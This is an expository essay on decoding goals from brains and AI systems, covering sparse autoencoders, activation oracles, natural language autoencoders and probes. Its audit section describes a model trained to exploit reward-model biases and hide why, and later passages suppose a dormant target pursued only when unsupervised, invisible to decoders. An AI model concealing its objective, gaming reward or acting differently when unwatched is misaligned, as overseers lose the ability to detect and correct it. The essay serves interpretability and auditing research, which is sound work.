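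Let X be a table of firing rates with one row per time point and one column per neuron. SCA compresses X into a few components, XU, and expands these back into firing rates with a second set of weights, V. It chooses U and V to minimise

L = ‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λ₁ Σ|XU| + λ₂ ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, weighted by W so that moments of high firing don't dominate it. The middle term sums the absolute values of all the components at all times, so it is small when most components are near zero. The last term is zero when the rows of V are perpendicular and have length one.

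To see how the middle term separates two processes, suppose preparation and movement each have size 1 for 100 milliseconds, at different times. If each component follows one process, the sizes add up to 200. Rotating the components by 45 degrees reconstructs the firing rates equally well, but both components then have size 0.71 throughout, and the total rises to 283. SCA therefore favours the unmixed version because its total is lower, while PCA treats the two versions as equally good.

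If the processes overlap for τ milliseconds, the unmixed total is still 200. The rotated components add up to 1.41 whenever either process is active, including during the overlap, so their total is 1.41 × (200 − τ). This falls below 200 when τ exceeds about 58.6. Zimnik and colleagues likewise report that SCA fails above an overlap of roughly 58 per cent. SCA then returns one component for what the two processes share and another for the difference between them.

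Researchers used SCA to extract eight components from the neural activity of monkeys reaching towards targets. Each component was active mainly in one phase of the task, either preparation, movement or posture (holding the arm in place). A supervised analysis that divided trials into only preparation and movement did not separate movement from posture, and demixed PCA, with reach direction as its label, mixed all three. Researchers had only recently recognised the posture signal, so a supervised method could realistically have missed it because nobody had labelled it. In a pedalling task, SCA also found components that were active for about half a second before the monkey stopped, which earlier work had not established.

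SCA doesn't seem to invent such divisions. When Zimnik and colleagues applied it only to the delay before a reach, when preparation is steady, its components were no more concentrated in time than those of a similar version of PCA. However, without the perpendicularity term and with too many components requested, SCA split outward and return reaches into largely separate components, even though another measure showed that the two kinds of reach shared many directions.

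The result most relevant to targets comes from an artificial network trained on fifteen tasks. In some tasks, the network had to remember a direction and later report either that direction or its opposite. One SCA component tracked the network's upcoming answer. However, that answer was a planned response within a single trial, not an outcome the network pursued through a series of actions.

### A dictionary of rare features

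The corresponding method for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of features from a learned dictionary. In its standard form it computes

f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e) and â = W_d f + b_d

where f is the list of feature activations and â is the reconstruction. The columns of W_d are the features' directions, usually fixed at length one, and b_e and b_d are constants. Training minimises

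L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over activations from a large collection of text. The penalty λ Σ fᵢ favours reconstructions that use few features. Nobody supplies labels during training. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

| | Sparse component analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Firing rates over the course of trials | Activations at many tokens |
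| Size | Fewer components than neurons | Usually more features than units |
| What is sparse | Each component's activity over time | The set of features active at each token |
| Directions | Close to perpendicular | May overlap |

The dictionary is larger than the layer because of superposition. Some neuroscientists have borrowed the method. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* applies sparse dictionary learning to brain recordings.

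### A target that is always active

Suppose a model has the same target at every token, which adds the same vector, of length 3, to every activation. A dictionary feature for the target would add 3λ to the training loss at each token. The constant b_d can supply the same vector without adding to the loss, so training will put the target there and leave it out of the dictionary. SCA also includes constant offsets, so it would miss a constant target in the same way. A researcher could examine b_d, but it also contains everything else that the model's activations have in common.

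A target that varies between runs can still be hard to recognise. Suppose that in the shopping agent example, the target "lowest price" and the context "groceries" each add a vector of length 1, in perpendicular directions. With a separate feature for each, the activations add up to 2 and the penalty is 2λ. A single feature for "lowest price while buying groceries" would point halfway between the two directions and give an equally good reconstruction. Its activation would be √2, so the penalty would be only about 1.41λ.

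If the dictionary has room, training will therefore favour eight combined features (two targets in four contexts) over six separate ones. Someone reading through the dictionary would find a feature for cheap groceries and another for cheap furniture, and might not realise that they share a target. SCA mixed processes that overlap too much for the same reason. It may be hard to isolate a lasting target with a sparse autoencoder, even if a probe with the right labels can read it easily.

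### Asking a model what an activation contains

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions such as "What is the secret word?" about activations from another copy of the same model. They insert an activation v into the oracle at a placeholder token, after its second layer:

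h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that token. Dividing v by its length lets the oracle accept activations of any size, but it also removes any variable the model stores in a magnitude code.

The training set contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, such as to act like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after the activation. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the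 oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent.

These models had simple trained-in goals, so the results are encouraging. But ordinary prompting, such as having the model complete a sentence that begins "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests. The oracles had also learned from the original models, before the secrets were trained in. A developer looking for an accidental target may not have a copy of the model from before it acquired that target.

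Karvonen and colleagues also examined models they had trained to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing agent received the oracle's description of how the activations had changed and scored about 2 out of 5 on average. That score means it identified the subject, such as risky finance, but did not detect that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

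### A description or a guess

An oracle is a capable language model, so it can give a plausible answer without reading much from the activation. It may recover the surrounding text from the activation and then reason about that text as any reader would, which researchers call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on one common set of tests, a model that saw only the text did at least as well as methods that read activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. It also describes oracles giving answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently inventing details when the researchers pressed for them.

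Asking about something the text doesn't contain can rule out text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles therefore read some information that came from the weights, though they were usually wrong.

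Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that part of the poor record came from how researchers had scored the answers. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle almost always answered "no" and was right half the time. But when given a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic case, it leaned more strongly towards "yes" on the sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

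They also tested a simple filter for guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained. The filter removes unstable guesses but can't remove a guess that the oracle makes every time. If the target were unknown, nobody could check whether a remaining answer was such a guess.

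Oracles have had mixed results against simpler methods. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the activations from 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, which was better than the model itself scored when answering from the full text. Given only the last activation, it scored 1.26. However, when they trained oracles further on specific classification tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes. A probe takes less compute and is at least as good when labels exist, so the main reason to use an oracle is to answer questions for which nobody has labels, though someone still has to think of the question.

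### Turning the description back into an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for a question. Their system, which they developed at Anthropic, has two language models. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

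‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a good description is one that allows an accurate reconstruction. Both models first learn from summaries that another model wrote, because without this step the descriptions sometimes turned into garbled text. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Like the oracles, they scale every activation to a fixed length, so they would also miss a magnitude code.

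Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, since the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

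The descriptions still contain many false claims, and further training did not make these rarer. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which a person can verify. Claims about the model's reasoning may be more reliable than these or less reliable.

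A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". The planned rhyme is a small target, but the experiment shows that the description had picked up something the model used.

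In another case, the model had to name an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not specify which number to choose. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

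The method also helped find a cause that no one was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

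### An audit for a hidden objective

The most direct test uses a model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025 with a hidden objective, so that researchers could practise finding one. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to get high scores from its reward model, the system that rates answers during training. It first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from rewarding chocolate in recipes to penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

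Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model to an AI agent, which could question it and use other tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, and finding the chocolate was not enough. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool but no access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without the tool, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

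Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the biases. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The earlier success may therefore have depended on the autoencoder being used to search for incriminating text. The verbaliser's training text also excluded the documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them.

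Searching the training data directly could work better than any of these tools. Agents that had only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, and the descriptions did not help them further. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they looked mainly there. This approach works only if the data contains recognisable signs of the objective, as it did here by design.

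The descriptions also depended on the depth at which the researchers read the activations. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model biases, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea behind them. Even the useful descriptions mostly showed what information the model had about its behaviour, so the agent had to combine them with the behaviour itself to conclude that the model was pursuing high scores. The agent also started with the information that the model was misaligned, which an overseer looking for an unsuspected target would not have.

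## Experiments that decode goals from brains and from AI agents

The agents that audited the reward-seeking model had to work out its objective. In most experiments on decoding goals, the researchers already know the goal because they assigned it to a person, an animal or an AI system. They then test whether a decoder can recover it. The results show how accurate such decoders can be and how many different things researchers call a goal.

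### Where a paralysed man meant to reach

A person who cannot move may still be able to plan movements, and a robotic arm could carry them out if a decoder could read the plan. In *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human*, Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues (2015) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, which lies between the sensory and motor parts of the brain and helps to plan actions. Their participant was a 32-year-old man whose limbs had all been paralysed since a spinal injury ten years earlier. He had two implanted arrays of 96 electrodes each, one in a region that was active when he imagined reaching and the other in a region active when he imagined grasping.

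In the main task, a target appeared at one of four positions and vanished. After a delay, the man imagined reaching to that position while a cursor moved across the screen, though on some trials a mask hid the cursor. During the delay he had a goal but had not begun the imagined movement, so the researchers could distinguish neurons that coded the goal from those that coded the path of the reach. Of 124 neurons with spatial tuning, 19 per cent coded only the goal, 54 per cent only the path, and 27 per cent both.

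A decoder identified the intended target more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, using the activity of fewer than 30 neurons during the delay, when no target was visible. The 90 per cent figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers pooled neurons from several days and used an algorithm to pick the most useful ones. But it is in line with earlier work in monkeys, cited in *Single trial prediction of self-paced reaching directions from EEG signals*, in which eight parietal neurons were enough to identify one of four reach targets with 64.4 per cent accuracy.

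The decoder might have been reading a memory of the flashed target instead of an intention to reach for it. To check this, Aflalo and colleagues ran a version in which a number told the man which of six positions to aim for, and the decoder did about as well. Gertz, Lingnau and Fiehler (2017), in *Decoding Movement Goals from the Fronto-Parietal Reach Network*, separated the two by scanning people's brains in a task where a rule required them to reach sometimes towards a visual cue and sometimes away from it, so the same cue could lead to different goals. They decoded the goal of the reach from parts of the premotor and parietal cortex.

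The neurons may instead have reflected where the man was directing his attention. Aflalo and colleagues reply that some neurons fired only for particular imagined actions, with nothing on the screen to attend to. One responded when he imagined moving his hand to his mouth, but not to his chin or ear. Many neurons also responded differently to an imagined reach with the left arm than to one with the right, or to an eye movement. Attention to a place should not depend on which arm he imagines using, so this is good evidence that attention doesn't explain the activity of the population as a whole, although some of the goal neurons could still have followed attention.

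### A readout that works for only one body part

Zhang, Aflalo and colleagues (2017), in *Partially Mixed Selectivity in Human Posterior Parietal Association Cortex*, studied a 59-year-old woman with a similar injury. She attempted or imagined moving her left or right hand or shoulder, which made eight conditions. An array four millimetres square recorded about 93 neurons per session. The researchers could decode all eight conditions, and most errors confused similar ones, such as attempting and imagining the same movement.

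They then held out whole conditions, as in the tests of cross-condition generalisation. A decoder trained only on shoulder movements to tell left from right performed at chance on hand movements, and vice versa. A decoder that told attempted from imagined movements failed in the same way. But a decoder that told hand from shoulder on one side of the body also worked on the other side, whether the woman attempted the movement or imagined it.

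A score at chance can mean that the decoder's training data were too narrow, as the example with two linear units showed. Here the likelier explanation is that the code for left and right is different for each body part. Let R and L be the population's responses to right-sided and left-sided movements, with subscripts for the hand and the shoulder. The two left-right changes have the dot product

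(R_hand − L_hand) · (R_shoulder − L_shoulder) = R_hand·R_shoulder − R_hand·L_shoulder − L_hand·R_shoulder + L_hand·L_shoulder

If the responses to hand movements are unrelated to the responses to shoulder movements, every term on the right is near zero, so the two changes are nearly perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues found low correlations between hand and shoulder responses, and high ones between the two sides of the body or between attempted and imagined movements of the same part. Many of the same neurons responded to both hand and shoulder movements, but in different patterns, although the summary by Vaccari and colleagues might suggest that the hand and shoulder had separate groups of neurons.

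The woman could still shrug her shoulders but could not move her hands, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore replaced the shrug with a shoulder movement she could no longer make, and the results were similar.

This is useful for a prosthesis, since one small array can control many parts of the body with little interference between them. But it is a problem for someone looking for an unknown goal. A decoder for "left" tested thoroughly on shoulder movements would have been useless for the hand, and nothing in the shoulder data would have revealed this.

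### Which task a monkey is doing

Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, looked for information about the current task, which lasts longer than one movement. Two macaques performed three tasks in each session. In two of the tasks, a cue indicated which corner of the screen to watch, and the monkey had to release a bar when a mark there became brighter. The cue appeared at that corner in one task and near the centre of the screen in the other. In the third task, the monkey had to remember where a spot had appeared and later move its eyes there.

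The researchers recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements. They collected 576 channels over 12 sessions, and each channel could pick up several neurons. The tasks came in blocks, so the monkey could know which task it was doing before the cue. Using demixed PCA on the last 200 milliseconds before the cue, the researchers found one component that separated the memory task from the two attention tasks and another that separated the two attention tasks. A decoder using the memory component correctly identified 80 per cent of memory trials.

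After the cue, 60 per cent of the channels were selective for both the task and the cued position. For 22 per cent of channels, the effect of position depended on the task, a property called nonlinear mixed selectivity. All 12 combinations of task and position could be decoded from one component better than chance, though with low accuracy.

It is less clear that the activity before the cue represents the task. The researchers subtracted each channel's activity between 500 and 200 milliseconds before the cue, which would remove any steady signal, such as one might expect for a rule that lasts a whole block. The remaining difference must have developed just before the cue. The cue always came 500 milliseconds after the monkey fixed its gaze in the memory task, and at least 700 milliseconds after in the attention tasks, so some of the difference could come from the time since the trial began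 or from expecting the cue.

The memory task also always came last, because the monkeys refused to do the attention tasks after it. It was the only task in which they indicated a position with their eyes. Mouille and colleagues showed that the memory component did not distinguish the first task in a session from the second, but it could still have distinguished the last task from the first two.

At most, the decoder recovered a rule about what to do with the next stimulus. The monkeys were presumably working for juice in all three tasks, and the decoder could not have detected that.

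### Mazes, cheese and the top-right corner

The first experiments on AI agents resemble the work on reaching, since they also looked for the place an agent was heading for. In 2023, as *High-level interpretability* describes, Colognese and Jose compared three networks that take a picture of a maze and choose where a mouse should move. Other researchers had trained two of them:

- The cheese agent had learned in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere in a 15-by-15 region, and it finds the cheese fairly reliably even in larger mazes.
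- The top-right agent had learned in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. It goes to that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.
- The control had the same design but random weights.

Colognese and Jose ran the networks on about 1,500 mazes with the objects in different places and trained linear probes on activations from many layers. Some probes predicted an object's coordinates from a whole layer. Others used the activations at a single position in a layer to predict whether the object was there, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

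They predicted that the cheese's location would be easier to decode from the later layers of the cheese agent than from those of the other two networks, because only the cheese agent needs it to choose its moves. The results matched this prediction. But the probes also scored above 0.5 on the random network, because its layers preserve the rough layout of the picture, including the cheese. The evidence therefore came from comparing the networks' scores, not from a high score on any one of them.

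In another test, the maze contained both the cheese and a red gem. Probes on the cheese agent's middle and later layers located the cheese and the mouse well but located the gem about as poorly as probes on the random network did. The gem was also harder to detect in the original picture, so the agent's target may not explain the whole gap. Colognese and Jose turned this result into a simple alarm that would stop an agent if its gem score exceeded its cheese score. They said such an alarm works only if someone already has a list of possible targets.

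The alarm has two other limits. An agent that avoids cheese would also need to locate it, so the probes could give the same scores for an agent that seeks cheese and one that avoids it. The probes also could not detect the top-right agent's target, because Colognese and Jose could decode the location of the top-right corner from all the networks, not only from that agent's. The top-right agent is a small-scale example of what an overseer most needs to detect, an agent with a target its trainers did not intend.

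### Redirecting the mouse

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a related agent trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. This agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so a single label such as "cheese agent" would not describe it.

Work by Turner and colleagues, which *High-level interpretability* summarises, went beyond decoding. They found channels (maps of the maze within a layer) that carried information about the cheese's location. They then changed where the agent went by adding a vector v to its activations as it ran:

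a′ = a + v

Changing an agent's behavior by editing its activations is better evidence than a probe's score, because it shows that the activations affect the agent's choices. An edit can also separate seeking from avoiding. If we make the activations indicate cheese in the bottom-left corner, a mouse that goes there is seeking cheese, and one that runs the other way is avoiding it. However, in terms of Chalmers's distinction, the edit changes where the agent believes the cheese is but leaves its tendency to go to cheese unchanged.

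### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran this kind of experiment on a language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. The model made the best possible move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, which were 7 squares on each side, and 79 per cent of the time on the largest, which were 15. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

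The researchers took activations from three layers, at the last few tokens before the model began to reason in text and at the last few after it finished. They gave a probe one activation vector and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding beyond the edge. By applying the probe to every square, they could draw a map of the grid as decoded from the activations.

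A small nonlinear network was correct about 70 per cent of the time. On 11 by 11 grids it was correct 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The nonlinear network's map was blurred, with several squares near the true goal labelled as the goal, but the network's best guess was on average less than two squares away.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. Their comparison can't show this, because the linear probe would have failed on almost any code. Its score for "goal" at the square (x, y) is

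score = w·a + ux + vy + c

where a is the activation vector and w, u, v and c are fitted constants. The term w·a is the same for every square in a grid, so the difference between the scores of two squares depends only on their coordinates and never on where the goal is. Suppose two of the model's units simply contained the goal's coordinates, g_x and g_y. A linear probe trained to output coordinates would read them perfectly, but this one could not use them to mark the right square. The nonlinear probe could, for example by calculating |x − g_x| + |y − g_y| and checking whether it is zero. The result is good evidence that the model's activations contain a rough map, but leaves the form of the code open.

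On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 86.9 per cent on the real grid. Its moves therefore fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map that was supposed to represent its beliefs. When a move was wrong on the real grid, it was right on the decoded map 58 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues infer from this that many of the errors came from a faulty map rather than a lack of direction. This may be true of some errors, but a move that is wrong on the real grid can also be right on the decoded map by chance, because on an open grid two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal is in a different row and column from the agent.

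The researchers tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, but this was less successful than the work on mazes. Changing a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. The model's choice of move changed only when they edited all the layers together, and only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the answer. A transformer can attend to the grid description at any point, so the copy of the map that the probe found may not be the one the model uses.

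### Reading moves in advance

Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves. The decoders had to output all ten at once, because a decoder that produced one move at a time could use each move to predict the next, and some of the plan would then come from the decoder instead of the model. The decoders were small transformers with one, two or four layers, trained on 3,000 runs.

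The two-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activations after the reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before it. A random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The later activations also gave better results for the first two, three and four moves. For five or more, the earlier activations were better, and from these the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the wider layout towards the immediate choice. The accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent over the same period, which fits their account.

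The 66 per cent is less impressive as a forecast than it sounds, because the model's own output predicts the next move far better than the decoder does. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The long-range result is more interesting because it comes from before the model has written anything. Paths through a grid often go straight, however, so random guessing, which would get five moves right in 0.1 per cent of runs, is too low a baseline. If the model kept going in the same direction 70 per cent of the time, a decoder that always answered "right" five times would be correct in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6 per cent, of runs. A fairer baseline would be the best prediction from the usual pattern of moves, without activations.

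The most suggestive result about targets came from behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its bad moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model learned to value keys from text about games. If so, the key was a small, unassigned target that competed with the assigned one. The map probes had no label for keys, so they could not have found this target.

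### Subgoals that nobody labelled for the model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google to imitate expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The models learned to predict what came next in records of what the experts observed and did, but the records did not label the experts' goals. The grid version had eight colours and four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit one after the other. Each task combined some of these subgoals.

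Linear probes could nevertheless identify the expert's current subgoal from the model's activations. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent halfway through the six-layer network, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among the four options. Perfect accuracy was probably impossible, because an expert's first few steps often fit more than one subgoal. The probe assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert moved.

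At this stage the model was representing someone else's goal. The researchers made it act on a subgoal by changing the residual stream at each time step:

e ← e + U_g e

Here e is the activation vector and U_g is a matrix the researchers trained for the subgoal g while keeping the model's own weights frozen. When they switched the matrices on one after another, the model completed longer sequences than any in its training, in new orders, with a high success rate. A similar method worked on a simulated four-legged robot that had to control eight joints.

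The matrices worked best in the middle of the network, but the probes worked well from the middle almost to the end. This is probably because the later layers turn the subgoal into a particular next move, so the subgoal is still readable there but changing it has less effect. An overseer who chose the layer with the highest probe accuracy could therefore intervene in the wrong place.

Success at steering doesn't prove that the model was already using the same representation, since the matrices were trained to produce the behaviour and could have added something new. Another experiment makes this less likely. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the metacontroller, to choose the matrices without any subgoal labels. At each step it blends a newly proposed code z̃ with the one already in use:

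z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

A β near 0 keeps the old code, and a β near 1 replaces it with the new one. The metacontroller received no signal when a subgoal ended, but it learned to keep β near 0 and raise it to 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed. This depended on keeping the imitation model frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning. The imitation model must therefore have contained a useful division into subgoals before the metacontroller was added.

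The codes were less reliable than the timing. When the researchers took codes that had led the robot to the blue square and used them in new layouts, its success rate at reaching blue rose from 23 to 36 per cent.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding goals without labels, but it depends on the subgoals changing during a run. The metacontroller processed the whole sequence during training and could find the points where a switch improved its predictions. If the target had stayed the same in every run, it would have had nothing to switch. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can absorb a constant target into its offset.

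### A robot that falls behind

Progress towards a goal may be easier to read than the goal itself. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, monitored π0.5, a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They trained a linear probe, using only successful runs, to predict the fraction of the task that remained, defined as 1 − t/T at step t of a run of T steps.

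On a new run, the monitor takes the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining and subtracts the fraction that remains at that point in an average successful run. If successful runs last 200 steps on average, half of the task should remain at step 100, so an estimate of 0.8 gives a score of 0.3. A high enough score raises an alarm. On a standard measure of how well such a score ranks failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monitor achieved 0.79 across six simulated tasks and 0.78 across six real ones.

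The probe is practical because successful runs provide the labels automatically and it adds almost no computation. But it only measures progress toward the assigned task. A high score means that the robot is not getting closer to the outcome in its instructions, and doesn't show whether the robot is stuck, confused or heading for something else.

### A location, a plan, a subgoal or a lasting target

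The word "goal" covers very different variables in these experiments, and they last for very different lengths of time.

| System | What the decoder recovered | How long it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Man imagining a reach | The endpoint of the movement | One trial |
| Woman attempting or imagining a movement | The kind of movement | One trial |
| Monkeys doing three tasks | The task, or something that differs between tasks | A block of trials |
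| Maze agent | The location of the cheese | One maze |
| GPT-OSS-20B | A rough map with the goal's location, and some coming moves | One grid for the goal, one step for a move |
| Imitation model | The expert's current subgoal | Until the expert reaches it |
| Robot | The share of the task that remains | Changes at every step |

The accuracies can't be compared directly, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. But the decoders did best where researchers had assigned a goal many times, with many different values, and where the goal was close to an action or a place. None of them recovered an aim that stayed the same across trials or runs, such as the monkeys' interest in juice or the cheese agent's preference for cheese.

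In the grid world, researchers told the model to reach the goal square in every run. Only the square's location varied, so a probe could learn only the location. The grids with keys would allow a better test, because researchers could tell the model to reach the goal square in one run and the key in another run on the same grid. They could train a probe to distinguish the two targets before the paths diverge, then apply it to runs in which the model is told to reach the goal but drifts towards the key. If the probe's reading changed to "key" before the model turned towards the key, the probe would have detected a target that came from the model's training instead of its instructions.

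## The argument from brain decoding to AI targets, premise by premise

Neuroscientists can separate variables that share the same neurons, and AI systems also mix variables in their units. One might therefore conclude that the decoders that work on brains could recover an AI system's target. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that AI researchers should borrow decoding and other methods from neuroscience. They list mixed selectivity among the problems the two fields share.

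However, most of the variables that decoders have recovered from brains are stimuli, movements or assigned tasks. To get from these to the target of an AI system, the argument needs five premises:

1. The target is present in the activations when researchers record them, and not only in the weights or the text.
2. A decoder can read the target's code, and the code stays the same from one situation to another.
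3. Researchers can vary and label the target independently of everything else.
4. The system uses what the decoder reads.
5. The decoder reads the system's own target, and not a goal that the system attributes to someone else.

### Is the target in the activations?

The man who imagined reaching had to keep each position in mind during the delay, so the experiment ensured that his goal was present in his neural activity. The electrodes could not have detected a goal stored only in the strengths of the connections between his neurons.

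An AI agent's target can be in its weights, or stay in the text until the agent uses it. But anything that affects the agent's choice of action has to do so through the activations. A target that the agent is currently pursuing must therefore affect the activations at some point before the action.

In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for information at this point by training linear probes on a language model's activations just before an agent's next action. The probes were trained to detect whether an agent on a long task needed to condense its accumulated history or retrieve evidence it had dropped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes at the last token scored 0.831 for condensing and 0.765 for retrieving, while probes on the average of all the tokens scored 0.712 and 0.696.

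Most of this information remained when the researchers cut the history to the task description and the last two rounds of interaction, about a quarter of the original text. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read an agent shortly before it acts. But a need to retrieve evidence is closer to the agent's next step than to its target. The shortened text also still included the task description, which specifies what the agent is supposed to achieve.

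A fixed target is harder to find because it may exist only in the weights. *High-level interpretability* points out that an agent looking for cheese needs to know both where the cheese is and what cheese looks like. The agent uses the location constantly to choose its path, but uses the appearance only to pick out which object's location matters. So even a fixed preference can leave a trace in the activations. The comparison between cheese and gem relied on such a trace, but the same approach failed for the top-right agent.

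The most serious exception is a dormant target. Suppose an agent would pursue a different outcome only if it could act without supervision. While it is supervised, its weights contain this disposition, but its activations may contain nothing about the outcome, in which case no decoder could find the target there. Researchers can try to construct a situation that triggers the target, but they would have to guess the trigger. The premise is therefore reasonable for a target in active use but may be false for a dormant one.

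### Can a decoder read the code, and does the code last?

Brain codes can change with time and context. The face neurons' code, for example, reversed within 20 milliseconds. A brain may also not represent the variable the researcher has in mind. *Perceptual uncertainty* reports that rats perceive the product of the amplitude and frequency of a vibration on their whiskers and cannot perceive the two separately. A vibration of 40 micrometres at 100 Hz therefore feels the same to them as one of 20 micrometres at 200 Hz. A researcher studying what guides the rat's judgement would do better to look for the product than for either variable.

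Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that artificial networks have a similar problem. Their representations often fail to line up with the natural variables of a subject, and their competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable only locally. A network of ReLU units divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each:

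f(x) = A_k x + b_k, for inputs x in region k

The thermostat with a dial has two such regions. When the room is colder than the dial setting, h₂ is zero and T + h₁ equals the setting. A decoder fitted only to winter records could learn this rule and ignore h₂. In summer, with the dial at 20 and the room at 25, h₁ is zero, so the decoder returns 25. The correct rule, T + h₁ − h₂, is just as simple, but the winter records don't show that h₂ matters.

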